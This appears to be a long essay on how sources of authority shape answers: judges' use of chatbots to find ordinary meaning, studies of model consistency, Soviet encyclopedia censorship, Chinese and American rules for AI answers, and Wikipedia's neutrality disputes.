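Some of the variation was significant, though. Four of Claude's ten replies included blocking someone's path, which a robber can do without touching anyone. According to Rosenbaum's opinion, the federal appeals court in Boston had approved a longer sentence for robbers who pointed guns at their victims, told them not to move and blocked one victim's path. A lawyer defending that decision could have quoted one of those four replies, and an opposing lawyer could have quoted one of the other six.

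The comparison with a street poll is also weak, because ten replies from one model are not the views of ten people. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable, such as how the government treats detained immigrants. The models' answers tended to align with people's but varied less. If the same is true of word meanings, a judge who gets thirty similar replies will overestimate how much the public agrees.

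Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals used ChatGPT for a different purpose in *Ross v. United States* (2025), in which his colleagues overturned a conviction for animal cruelty. He asked it whether leaving a dog in a car for more than an hour in 98-degree heat was harmful. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes this as a test of what counts as common knowledge. ChatGPT is better suited to that question than to whether a particular dog suffered, because its training text shows what many people believe. But a prosecutor has to prove harm to the particular dog, and ChatGPT has no direct evidence of that.

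### Testing the models against ordinary people

At a Supreme Court argument in 2020, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful way to settle questions about ordinary meaning was probably to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. Researchers have since used polls to test language models. A good guide to ordinary meaning should give answers that match most people's, and should not change them when someone rewords the question without changing its meaning.

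Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short stories about insurance claims, for which an earlier team had collected about 30 answers each from American speakers. They tested 15 models, from the tiny, outdated GPT-2 to GPT-4, on each story with nine wordings of the question. They asked whether the customer was covered, "yes or no" in one wording and "no or yes" in another. In others, they asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the customer was covered.

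Of the 2,070 combinations of model and story, only nine produced the same judgment under all nine wordings. With the simplest wording, three models gave the same answer to every story, so their answers probably didn't depend on the details. The share of claims that Llama's 70-billion-parameter models approved changed by about 45 percentage points when the statement they had to agree with was reversed.

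The figure of nine makes the better models look less consistent than they were. Some wordings contained double negatives, which also confuse people, and one differing answer among the nine wordings counted as inconsistency. GPT-4 gave the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings for 125 of the 138 stories. That is far from random, but still too unreliable for a judge who asks only once.

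The researchers also measured how well each model's answers predicted what most people thought. These are the results for the two best models, with the wording that suited each one:

| Method | Agreement with most people |
|---|---|
| Always answering that the customer is covered | 61% |
| Llama 70B, tuned to follow instructions | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 83% |

Even these scores are inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to set the cutoff between yes and no for each model. GPT-4 also made some confident mistakes. In one story, a sculptor filled her bathtub with paint, the tub cracked, and the paint damaged her walls. Her insurance covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favored paying her claim, but only 17% of people did.

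Purushothama and colleagues argued that a tool that is wrong about one time in six is no use to a judge. Martinez's *Traditional and Computational Canons* compared models with judges and was more favorable to the models. Using wording from real court cases, it found that GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of items, and that leading models predicted public agreement about as well as judges did. Comparing models with judges is fairer than considering the models' error rate alone, because a court that ignores the models still has to rely on a judge who makes mistakes. By this comparison, the models offered a cheap second opinion but no clear gain in accuracy.

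Researchers disagree more about how much wording matters. Jonathan Choi, a law professor, had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes. He found that several models' answers shifted considerably from one paraphrase to another. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi measured the spread of the answers but did not report how often the final verdict changed. The objection is reasonable, since a model that goes from 90% to 70% in favor of coverage still favors coverage. Some of Choi's paraphrases also changed the wording substantially, so part of the shift may have been justified.

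Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) tested only Newsom's two examples, and they set out to make the models change their answers. They succeeded by making small edits to his questions. Their tests can't show how often an honest judge would get a misleading answer, but they suggest that a lawyer could reword a question to get an answer that helps a client.

Most of these experiments used models that are now several generations old. In a follow-up published in 2026, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 on similar insurance stories, with newly collected human answers. When the model reasoned before answering, rewording the question changed its answers relatively little, but they still did not match people's well. OpenAI has since released stronger models, whose answers are probably at least as stable, but it is less clear that they will match people's better. A model that reasons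 carefully about a policy may reach the same conclusion as a good lawyer, which can differ from what most customers would think.

### What changes when a judge consults a model

Judges use dictionaries and language models in much the same way. They choose which ones to consult, often when they already have a view of the case, and they can leave out results that don't support that view. They may also turn a description of how people use a word into a binding rule.

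A judge can choose from a limited number of dictionaries but can reword a question to a chatbot indefinitely. Newsom's practice of publishing every question would help if other judges followed it, but nobody could tell whether a less careful judge had left some out. Opponents would also struggle to repeat an old query, because companies replace their models. Google had already retired Bard by the time Newsom's opinion in *Snell* appeared.

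Textualists want to know what a word meant when a law passed, which is also harder to learn from a chatbot than from a dictionary. Scalia could open a 1934 dictionary to see how its editors defined "modify." A chatbot learns from texts of many periods, and Newsom hoped engineers would find a way to limit its answers to one period.

The largest change is that a model can apply a word to the facts of a case. Scalia could not look up in Webster's Third whether the agency had modified its rule, but Newsom could ask ChatGPT whether a trampoline was landscaping, and it readily answered that it could be. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* argues that a judge who asks a model for a word's ordinary meaning assumes that there is one correct answer. That assumption is harder to maintain with a dictionary, because its numbered senses show that people use the word in more than one way. Bard's reply about the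 trampoline also showed more than one meaning, in a small table that gave a broad definition, a narrow one and the result under each.

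## The Great Soviet Encyclopedia and government rules for AI answers

American judges can choose among dictionaries because rival publishers write them, but Soviet readers had much less choice. By 1922 the Bolshevik government had nationalized every registered publishing house in Russia, including Brockhaus-Efron, which was famous for its encyclopedias. In 1924 the government set up a publisher for the new *Great Soviet Encyclopedia*. Older encyclopedias had often printed contradictory opinions, but the founders of this one wanted a uniform view of the world based on Marxist philosophy, as Vladimirsky explains in *Knowledge is Power* (2019), a history of the first two editions.

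### Three editions

The first edition of the Great Soviet Encyclopedia appeared in 65 volumes between 1926 and 1947. Many contributors had begun their careers before the revolution, and the early volumes included some views that were not Marxist. Stalin's purges followed in 1937 and 1938. Ten of the twelve department editors listed in the first volume fell victim to repression or died. In June 1937 the editor in chief, the scientist Otto Schmidt, told the party leadership that many biographies needed rewriting. He suggested a special binding that would make it easy to replace pages that contained political errors.

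The government controlled the second edition much more tightly. In February 1949 the Council of Ministers, the Soviet cabinet, published a decree criticizing the first edition for ignoring important Soviet events and misjudging some political figures. The decree ordered the new editors to emphasize the achievements of socialism and to produce a guide for every Soviet citizen. The editorial board included Petr Pospelov, who edited the party newspaper *Pravda* and had helped write the official history of the party.

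Each entry went through several rounds of approval. An editor responsible for a group of related subjects approved the draft and sent it out for a second opinion, and other departments reviewed it if it touched on their subjects. Separate staff checked the dates, events and bibliography, and a senior editor signed off on every round. This procedure gave readers less reason to trust the encyclopedia than it normally would, because the staff checked facts against officially approved sources. They could make an entry agree with the party's account but could not discover that the account was wrong.

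The third edition, in 30 volumes, came out between 1969 and 1978. It was less crudely political, but party officials still supervised the publisher.

### The Bering Sea pages

Volume five of the second edition contained a long article on Lavrenty Beria, who had run Stalin's secret police, and a separate portrait of him. Stalin died in March 1953. Beria's rivals arrested him that summer and had him shot in December.

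Early in 1954, according to Brumberg, who edited an American government journal on communism, subscribers received a letter from the publisher. In Time's translation, it recommended that they remove pages 21 to 24 and the portrait "with scissors or a razor blade". According to a fuller version in iBookBinding's *Soviet Censorship Bookbinding Tutorial*, they were to leave a margin and paste the new pages onto it. The publisher enclosed replacement pages with text and photographs on the Bering Sea and the Bering Strait, which fell at the same place in the alphabet. The article on the strait was four times as long as the one on the sea because the editors had a gap to fill.

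Vladimirsky writes that subscribers also had to send the old pages back. The letter only "recommended" the change, but few people can have felt safe keeping a flattering article about an executed traitor. The change hid the article from anyone who opened the volume later, but it showed every current subscriber exactly what the publisher had removed. Subscribers to Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, by contrast, never heard about their printer's secret cuts.

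### Genetics

Readers might have expected political editing in the pages on Beria, a politician, but they had less reason to expect it in biology. In August 1948, six months before the decree, the agronomist Trofim Lysenko announced that the party's Central Committee had approved his attack on genetics. Lysenko rejected the theory of genes and held that plants and animals could pass on characteristics acquired during their lives. Soviet institutes then dismissed many geneticists.

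The second edition took Lysenko's side and treated standard genetics as a false science. Its first editor in chief, the physicist Sergei Vavilov, was the brother of Nikolai Vavilov, a plant geneticist who had opposed Lysenko and died in prison in 1943.

The encyclopedia's rules made the problem worse by requiring contributors to cite Marxist classics on every subject, including animal husbandry. Vladimirsky also found that the bibliographies lacked up-to-date foreign sources. A farmer who looked up livestock breeding therefore got the approved theory, with political quotations, and little help in finding the foreign research that contradicted it. Lysenko lost his influence in the mid-1960s, and the third edition presented genetics as an ordinary science.

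### What readers believed

The encyclopedia's sales are weak evidence of whether people trusted it. The publisher printed 300,000 copies of the second edition, but the state guaranteed some of the subscriptions. Students used the first edition instead of textbooks and probably had to learn its version of events whether they believed it or not.

Readers' letters are better evidence. In 1929 subscribers complained that the volumes were coming out too slowly. After Nikita Khrushchev denounced Stalin in February 1956, readers wrote to demand historical justice and objectivity, and some wanted the publisher to revise the whole work. The publisher replaced some entries and added a volume of corrections in 1957. The later letters show that some readers could recognize distortions, but Khrushchev had just made such criticism safe, so the letters can't show how many of those readers had doubted the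 same entries in 1950.

As late as 1989, party officials pressed the encyclopedia's editors to describe Lenin as "the great leader and teacher", according to the Los Angeles Times article *When Facts Become Fiction* (1991). In 1991 the publishers told the newspaper that they wanted to tell the truth but "don't know where it lies anymore".

### What China requires of AI companies

The Chinese government controls AI answers mainly through private companies. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. Under Article 4, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, anyone who provides or uses such a service must "uphold the Core Socialist Values". These are twelve official values, including democracy, freedom and patriotism. In China the party decides what democracy means, although it is one of Gallie's essentially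 contested concepts.

Article 4 also bans content "inciting subversion of national sovereignty or the overturn of the socialist system", as quoted in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026). It bans content that endangers national security, harms the country's image, or undermines "national unity and social stability". Its other provisions, on matters such as discrimination and privacy, are less distinctive.

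The final version was milder than the April 2023 draft. It called for companies to take effective measures toward its goals instead of requiring them to succeed in every case, The Decoder reported. It also exempted companies and researchers that do not offer their models to the public in mainland China. But a public service that could influence opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register with the government before it launches. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had done so, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia.

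Later technical guidance, from February 2024, directs companies to test their models on two sets of questions. A model should refuse nearly all of the first set and answer nearly all of the second, which includes questions about Chinese politics and history. A company therefore can't comply by refusing every political question and has to produce acceptable answers. Since September 2025, separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content.

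The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, also enforces the rules. Between April and July 2025 it ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology". Pan and Xu quote the regulator's report that one developer, BaiChuan, had stopped using questionable data sources and that others had become better at blocking politically sensitive content.

### Refusals and altered answers

Pan and Xu tested nine models from 2023 and 2025 on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They asked each question in 100 separate conversations. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

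| Model | Year tested | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60% |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32% |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10% |
| Five models from outside China | 2023 and 2025 | 0% to 3% |

When a model refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. Pan and Xu also counted answers that left out or contradicted the essential facts. DeepSeek gave such answers about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese models BaiChuan and ChatGLM gave inaccurate answers only about 8% of the time, which is within the range for the models from outside China.

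These differences could have causes other than regulation. Chinese models might be weaker, or might have learned from already censored Chinese websites. Pan and Xu found a much smaller gap in refusals on 30 less sensitive questions, which is evidence against the models just being weaker. Switching from Chinese to English also made less difference than switching from a Chinese model to a foreign one, so the language of the training text probably does not explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the measures took effect, refused least. That is consistent with regulation having an effect, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove the cause.

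In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a better design for separating political restrictions from general caution. They gave ten models political requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. A model that was only cautious about protests would have refused in all three settings.

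In another experiment, Liu and colleagues varied whether a request involved organizing people and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organizing mattered more, and the Chinese models refused more often to help with collective action even when it was peaceful and supported the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left up harsh criticism but removed posts that could lead to street protests. The models were less selective than those censors and also refused some criticism unrelated to organizing. In Chinese, they more often dodged a question instead of openly refusing it.

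Models from other countries refuse political questions too. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of questions about political figures, found that the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese than in other languages. Some of these refusals were harmless, because a model's statement that it has no information about a minor politician may be true.

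Governments can also influence answers without regulating AI. In a 2026 study in *Nature*, researchers trained an open model further on Chinese state-coordinated media, and it then gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions, according to CSMaP, a research center at New York University. Commercial chatbots were also more favorable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. UC San Diego reports that the researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries. An American company may therefore pass on some of the Chinese government's views even if it has never dealt with a Chinese regulator.

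### The American order on "woke AI"

The United States government has tried to influence AI answers as a customer. On July 23, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, which the Federal Register (2025) prints in full:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
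- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

The last exception is fairly generous, since a company could arguably comply by telling users which judgments it had built in.

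*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office (OMB), explains how to apply the order. It requires federal agencies to write the principles into their contracts, so it affects companies only if they sell to the government. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, instructions for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies may also ask for the results of political bias tests or details of any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. An agency can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

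The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its first draft, in March 2026, named DEI as an ideological dogma and could have made a vendor pay for shutting down a model that broke the rules, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026). A trade group representing Microsoft and OpenAI objected that language models produce probable answers and cannot guarantee accuracy. It asked for a standard of "commercially reasonable efforts", according to a Taiwanese news summary, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

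The industry got much of what it wanted. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause GSA issued in the fall calls for "reasonable efforts" to make models accurate and objective, and no longer bans partisan judgments. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on October 19. A day later, the Pentagon told its buyers in a memo that they must comply with the White House directives, and gave them contract language for enforcing the original principles (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

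### Arguments over the order

Supporters argue that a government should be able to refuse to buy a product that misleads its staff. The order says Washington should be "hesitant to regulate" models in the private market, as quoted in Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). It also cites a real case of an AI model changing the race or sex of popes and Vikings in pictures. More recently, the *Washington Post* tested chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. According to 商傳媒, Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments 43% of the time and both sides 47% of the time. It never gave only right-leaning arguments. These results depend on which issues the testers choose and how they define left-leaning, but they make it hard to dismiss the complaint as invented.

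Critics reply that officials will decide what counts as neutral. The order's only example of a dogma is one that the president's opponents tend to support. In *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". She agreed that bias in AI models was a significant problem but wanted requirements that contractors could understand. Merve Hickok (2026), by contrast, argues that the budget office's guidance is too weak because it lets vendors evaluate themselves.

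The critics are right that the neutrality principle is vague, and the truth-seeking principle is easier to defend. An official can check whether a model gave the wrong date for a battle, but whether it was neutral about affirmative action depends on which views deserve a hearing, and the order gives no rule for deciding that. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another critic, thought the final clause left less room for political abuse than the earlier drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

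### Three kinds of government control

All three governments claimed to be protecting the truth, but they took very different amounts of power over what people could read.

| | Soviet encyclopedia | Chinese measures | American order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Party and government officials, through a state publisher | Regulators, through private companies | Federal agencies, as buyers |
| Is the rule public? | The 1949 decree was, but many instructions were not | The measures are, but companies' filters are not | Yes, including the contract clause |
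| What it covers | The whole encyclopedia, in a country with no free press | AI services offered to the public in mainland China | Models the government buys |
| Can a reader see a change? | Yes, with the Beria pages, but rarely otherwise | Refusals are visible, but altered answers often are not | Only if the company or agency discloses it |

Soviet editors who displeased the party could lose their lives. A Chinese company that breaks the rules risks fines or closure, and its users can't easily compare its answers with ChatGPT's because the government has blocked ChatGPT since 2023. An American company that rejects the order loses federal contracts but can sell the same model to everyone else under its own rules. Critics can also object in public, and GSA rewrote its clause after they did.

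The American order could still affect people outside the government. A company may find it cheaper to adjust one model for all its customers than to maintain a separate version for federal agencies. The public would then get answers shaped by a government contract it has not seen.

Changes to an AI model are also easier to hide than changes to a printed book. The Soviet publisher had to ask its subscribers to cut out the Beria pages. A company can change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, whether to obey a government or, as with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, its owner. Someone who then asks about Liu Xiaobo has no printed copy of the old answer to compare with the new one.

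## Wikipedia's neutral point of view

Wikipedia stores nearly every version of every article, with the time of each change and the account that made it, so anyone can look up how it described Liu Xiaobo five years ago. Unpaid volunteers write the articles, mostly under pseudonyms, and almost anyone can join them. Because Wikipedia can't win trust through famous contributors, the way Britannica did with Maxwell and Huxley, its authority rests mainly on its procedures.

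In 2000 Jimmy Wales, an internet entrepreneur, and Larry Sanger, a philosopher, launched Nupedia, a free online encyclopedia whose articles had to pass academic review. After two years it had only 24 complete articles, according to the University of New Mexico's *Wikipedia and the Wisdom of the Crowd*. In January 2001 they opened Wikipedia, a site that any visitor can edit, to collect rough drafts for Nupedia. Within three years Wikipedia had more articles than Britannica.

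### The rules

Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy originally called for writing on which "both supporters and opponents can agree". People who disagree about abortion, for instance, might still accept the same account of what each side believes. Editors must now represent all the significant views that reliable sources have published, fairly and in proportion. Under the verifiability policy, readers must be able to check the material against a published source. Another policy bans original research, so editors can't use an article to announce their own discoveries, even correct ones.

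Editors handle opinions mainly through attribution. They may not write that John Doe is the best baseball player, but they may report that well-known baseball figures praised him, or give his batting average and let readers judge. Uncontested facts need no attribution, because writing that a source "believes the sky is blue" would suggest that somebody doubts it. Editors therefore have to decide whether people seriously contest a claim before they word it, and many of their hardest arguments are about that.

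Under the rule of due weight, editors are supposed to decide how much space a view gets by its prominence in reliable sources, not its popularity with the public or among themselves. As a test, Wales suggested in 2003 that editors should easily find standard reference texts that support a majority view, and prominent people who hold a significant minority view. The view of a tiny minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true, except perhaps in an article of its own. The article on the Earth therefore leaves out people who think it is flat.

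This rule is meant to prevent false balance. The policy gives the example of a sentence in which Simon Wiesenthal describes the Holocaust and David Irving disputes his account. The sentence would make an overwhelming consensus look like a disagreement between two men.

Under these rules, Wikipedia follows the published experts of its time, even when they are wrong. In 1911 the rules would have required editors to report much of what Joyce wrote about race, though with attribution and alongside Boas's objections.

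Much then depends on which sources count as reliable. Editors publicly list their ratings of often-disputed sources, which run from "generally reliable" down to "deprecated". Anyone can read the discussions behind the ratings, and a source's rating may vary by subject. In June 2024 editors rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. They still accepted it on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism were not involved. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimize it.

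### How editors settle a dispute

Every article has a talk page, where editors argue about its wording. When they settle an argument, they often do so through a compromise that leaves both sides' opinions unchanged. *Do Experts or Crowd-Based Models Produce More Bias?* (Greenstein and Zhu, 2018) describes two camps that fought over gun control. Neither persuaded the other, but they eventually agreed on how to express each point of view.

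If editors on a talk page can't agree, they can mark the article as disputed and invite others to comment. An uninvolved editor then sums up the discussion and is supposed to weigh the arguments under Wikipedia's policies instead of counting votes. Administrators, experienced volunteers with extra powers, can lock a page while this goes on. An elected Arbitration Committee can ban people for misconduct but does not normally rule on what an article should say.

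The committee has imposed special rules on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Only people with 500 edits and an account at least 30 days old can work on those articles. This keeps out many vandals and throwaway accounts, but it also keeps out newcomers who know the subject well, and the World Jewish Congress complained that it excluded many Israelis. In January 2025 the committee banned eight editors from the subject for their conduct rather than their views. News reports described six of them as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel.

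### "Gaza genocide"

In July 2024, after two months of debate, editors renamed the article "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" to "Gaza genocide". According to Wikipedia's NPOV dispute page, a title can itself imply a point of view. Editors may use a judgmental name if reliable sources commonly use it, as with "Boston Massacre", but a descriptive title should be neutral. It therefore matters whether "Gaza genocide" is the established name of an event or a description that assumes the answer to a disputed question.

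The text went further than the title. By November 2025 the opening sentence stated, without attribution, that Israel was carrying out the "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people". An editor had locked the page on October 28 after more disputes. An earlier version of Al Jazeera's *Why did Wikipedia editor block edits to the ‘Gaza genocide’ page?* (2025) said that Wales had locked it, an error Al Jazeera later corrected.

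On November 2 Wales wrote on the talk page that the article "fails to meet our high standards". He proposed an opening that said governments, NGOs and legal bodies had "described or rejected the characterization" of Israel's actions as genocide. He also reminded editors that the neutrality policy was "non-negotiable" and that they could not override it by consensus, according to Ynet's *Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales intervenes over ‘Gaza genocide’ page, citing anti-Israel bias*. The Jewish Chronicle reported that he was leading a working group on neutrality at the time.

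Many editors were angry. One told Wales to "show your homework" and argue his position, and added that he "is just an editor" (Wilmot, *A Wikipedia Of Alternative Facts?*, 2026). Another called his statement "patronising" (NationofChange, *Wikipedia founders face backlash over push to rewrite ‘Gaza genocide’ entry*, 2025). In a December letter published by CAIR (2025), an American Muslim civil rights group, 43 organizations accused Wales and Sanger, who had also objected to the article, of attempted censorship. They argued that the same "both sides" approach could legitimize Holocaust denial. They also called Wales unfit to comment because he had described himself as a strong supporter of Israel and accepted a $1 million award from Tel Aviv University.

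Wales's background may explain why he chose this article, but it does not affect whether he read the policy correctly. The rule against stating seriously contested claims as fact gave him a good argument. Israel, along with some other governments and some scholars, rejects the charge of genocide. The International Court of Justice has ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts but has not issued a final judgment in South Africa's case. The letter's comparison to Holocaust denial is weak because Holocaust deniers have no similar support.

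The due weight rule also supported the editors. A UN commission of inquiry, the International Association of Genocide Scholars, several human rights groups and many legal scholars had concluded that Israel was committing genocide. Wales's sentence didn't show how specialists were divided. An opening that named the main bodies on each side would have done so, and would also have answered his complaint about attribution. But editors could reply that attributing a conclusion most specialists share would make a fact look like an opinion, as it would with the statement that the sky is blue.

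Choosing between these readings of the policy means deciding how strong the consensus is and whose opinion counts toward it, since genocide scholars, courts and governments may not agree. Some scholars also define genocide more broadly than the Genocide Convention, which requires an intent to destroy a group in whole or in part, so people who agree on the facts might still disagree, as with Orbán.

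Wales was right that editors can't override the policy by consensus, but someone has to decide what it requires in a particular case, and on Wikipedia the editors do. In late 2026 the article's title was unchanged and its first sentence still stated the genocide as fact. Readers learned of the dispute only later in the introduction, which listed the bodies that agreed it was genocide, gave Israel's denial and mentioned that some academics and countries challenged the finding.

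### Accuracy

Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of Britannica, argued in 2004 that Wikipedia's readers couldn't know whether a passage had been there for three years or three minutes. The edit history shows this, but few people who want a quick answer would check it.

The best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy came in December 2005, when the journal *Nature* asked specialists to review 42 pairs of science articles from Wikipedia and Britannica without telling them which was which. They found about four errors per article in Wikipedia and three in Britannica, including some serious errors in both.

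Britannica published a long rebuttal, complaining that *Nature* had given some reviewers extracts or rearranged text instead of complete articles, and had not checked whether the errors they reported were real. *Nature* stood by its results. The complaints were reasonable, but they applied at least partly to both encyclopedias, so it is hard to say how much fixing these problems would have changed the comparison. Even on *Nature*'s figures, Wikipedia had about a third more errors. The result impressed people because they had expected a far larger gap between volunteers and experts. The study covered only science, where reviewers can usually agree on what an error is.

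### Slant

Slant is harder to measure, because there is no agreed correct version of an article on abortion or taxes. Greenstein and Zhu avoided this problem by comparing 3,918 pairs of Wikipedia and Britannica articles on American politics, as they appeared in June 2012. They counted how often the articles used 1,000 phrases that earlier researchers had linked to one party or the other. Republicans in Congress, for example, tended to say "death tax" where Democrats said "estate tax". Greenstein and Zhu defined an article's slant as the direction in which it leaned, and its bias as its distance from the center in either direction.

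| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 4,113 words | 1,778 words |
| Articles with at least one partisan phrase | 73% | 34% |
| Average slant | More Democratic | Less Democratic |
| Bias per article | Higher | Lower |
| Bias per word | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

Both encyclopedias leaned Democratic. Their slant differed significantly in only four of 23 subject categories. Wikipedia was more Democratic on civil rights, corporations and government, and more Republican on immigration. Much of its extra bias came from its longer articles, which have more room for partisan phrases.

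Bias fell as people revised the articles, but slowly. Doubling the number of revisions lowered it by about 0.01 on the researchers' scale, while doubling an article's length raised it by about 0.02. The average article in the sample had 1,924 revisions, still too few to eliminate the difference in bias between Wikipedia and Britannica. Quartz's *Wikipedia's not as biased as you might think* reports that the difference had disappeared in the most revised quarter of articles.

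An obvious weakness of the method is that its center is the midpoint between the two American parties, which needn't be the most accurate position on any question. The method also counted "civil rights" as a Democratic phrase, though an article on the subject can hardly avoid it. Greenstein and Zhu tried to address this by repeating the analysis with only the 638 phrases that had an alternative wording, and got similar results.

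More recent studies have found different kinds of slant. In a 2015 experiment, researchers added well-sourced praise and criticism to biographies of American senators. Editors removed the criticism more often and faster than the praise for sitting senators of either party, but not for retired or dead ones. In 2024 the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia tended to describe public figures on the right more negatively than those on the left. This could reflect biased editors, biased sources or real differences between the people, and counting negative words can't distinguish between these explanations.

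*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) used language models to rate how favorably articles portrayed politicians. The politicians' ideology explained about 6% of the variation in Wikipedia's scores, compared with 22% for Grokipedia. That suggests ideology had only a modest effect on Wikipedia's portrayals, although the models disagreed about what was neutral. Claude, for instance, rated articles in both encyclopedias as more favorable to their subjects than Mistral did.

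### Why opponents may improve an article

Revision may help because it brings in people who disagree. *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2017) estimated Wikipedia editors' politics from how much text each had added to articles about American liberalism and conservatism. It found that articles on politics, social issues and science were better when written by teams with a balance of strongly liberal and strongly conservative editors than by one-sided or moderate teams.

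The effect was greatest in politics, where a one-unit increase in a team's political spread multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by almost 19, compared with about two for social issues and science. One unit is the whole scale, from a team that all leans the same way to one split evenly between the two extremes. Most real teams differ by far less, so the difference in their odds is also much smaller.

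On talk pages, the most politically mixed teams wrote more, covered a narrower range of subjects and used a wider range of words. They cited Wikipedia's policies more often, especially those on neutrality and original research, and their discussions were less abusive. One editor recalled a dispute over the meaning of "refugee" that ended with legal arguments "that would convince an impartial observer". Disputes between a lone editor and a like-minded group went worse and often ended in a ban.

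Shi and colleagues admitted that editors who choose to work with opponents may be unusual, so forcing other editors together might not have the same effect. The evidence on editors' politics was also thin, because the study checked it against the self-reported party of only 28 editors. A computer program rated the articles' quality from features of the text, and its ratings don't measure whether a well-organized article is fair.

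The history of Wikipedia in other languages supports their explanation. Far-right nationalists controlled the Croatian edition for most of the 2010s, and rules about neutrality gave readers little protection once everyone enforcing them had the same politics. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) compared the Croatian edition with related ones and found that people regarded the political divisions among Serbian editors as a strength.

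### The critics

Sanger left Wikipedia in 2002 and has since become its best-known critic. He argues that it now takes a "globalist, academic, secular, progressive" view of the world. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* describes Sanger's 2025 proposal that Wikipedia identify its arbitrators and other powerful editors, abolish what he calls source blacklists, and allow competing articles with declared viewpoints. Abortion, for example, might have a "pro-life" article and a "pro-choice" one.

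Sanger's main objection is to the rule against false balance. He argues that applying it means picking "winners and losers" without regard to what the general population believes, and that this contradicts the original policy. He is right that Wikipedia has become more willing to take a position. Sverrir Steinsson reached a similar conclusion in the *American Political Science Review* in 2023, and traced the change partly to new interpretations of the rules and the departure of editors who favored fringe theories. But Steinsson thought the change had made Wikipedia more reliable. It was also a change of degree, since Wales had told editors as early as 2003 to leave out the views of tiny minorities.

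Giving views space according to their popularity would work badly for questions such as whether vaccines cause autism, which most people can't investigate for themselves. This approach is more reasonable for questions of value, where a professor has no special claim to be right about how to weigh a fetus's interests against a woman's. Competing articles would make each side's position clearer, as the *Catholic Encyclopedia* did. But the two sides would no longer have to agree on a text, and the research by Shi and colleagues suggests that having to agree is what improves articles.

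Sanger also complains that editors accept CNN and *The Washington Post* while rejecting conservative outlets such as *The Federalist* and *The Epoch Times*. DiResta, who studies online propaganda, replies that Wikipedia publishes its rules and that anyone can join the argument over a source. She sees the complaints as an attempt to get discredited stories accepted. Some of the complaints surely are, but if most of the accepted outlets lean left on a subject, articles about it will tend to lean left too, even when every editor follows the rules.

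Politicians have taken up these complaints. In May 2025, 23 members of the House of Representatives asked the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, how it prevented bias against Israel. They cited an ADL report that alleged a campaign by "bad-faith editors". The historian Shira Klein said the report misrepresented her research, although her co-author Jan Grabowski disagreed. In August, Republicans on the House Oversight Committee opened an inquiry into organized attempts to manipulate articles. According to DiResta, Republicans in Congress also demanded the names of volunteer arbitrators.

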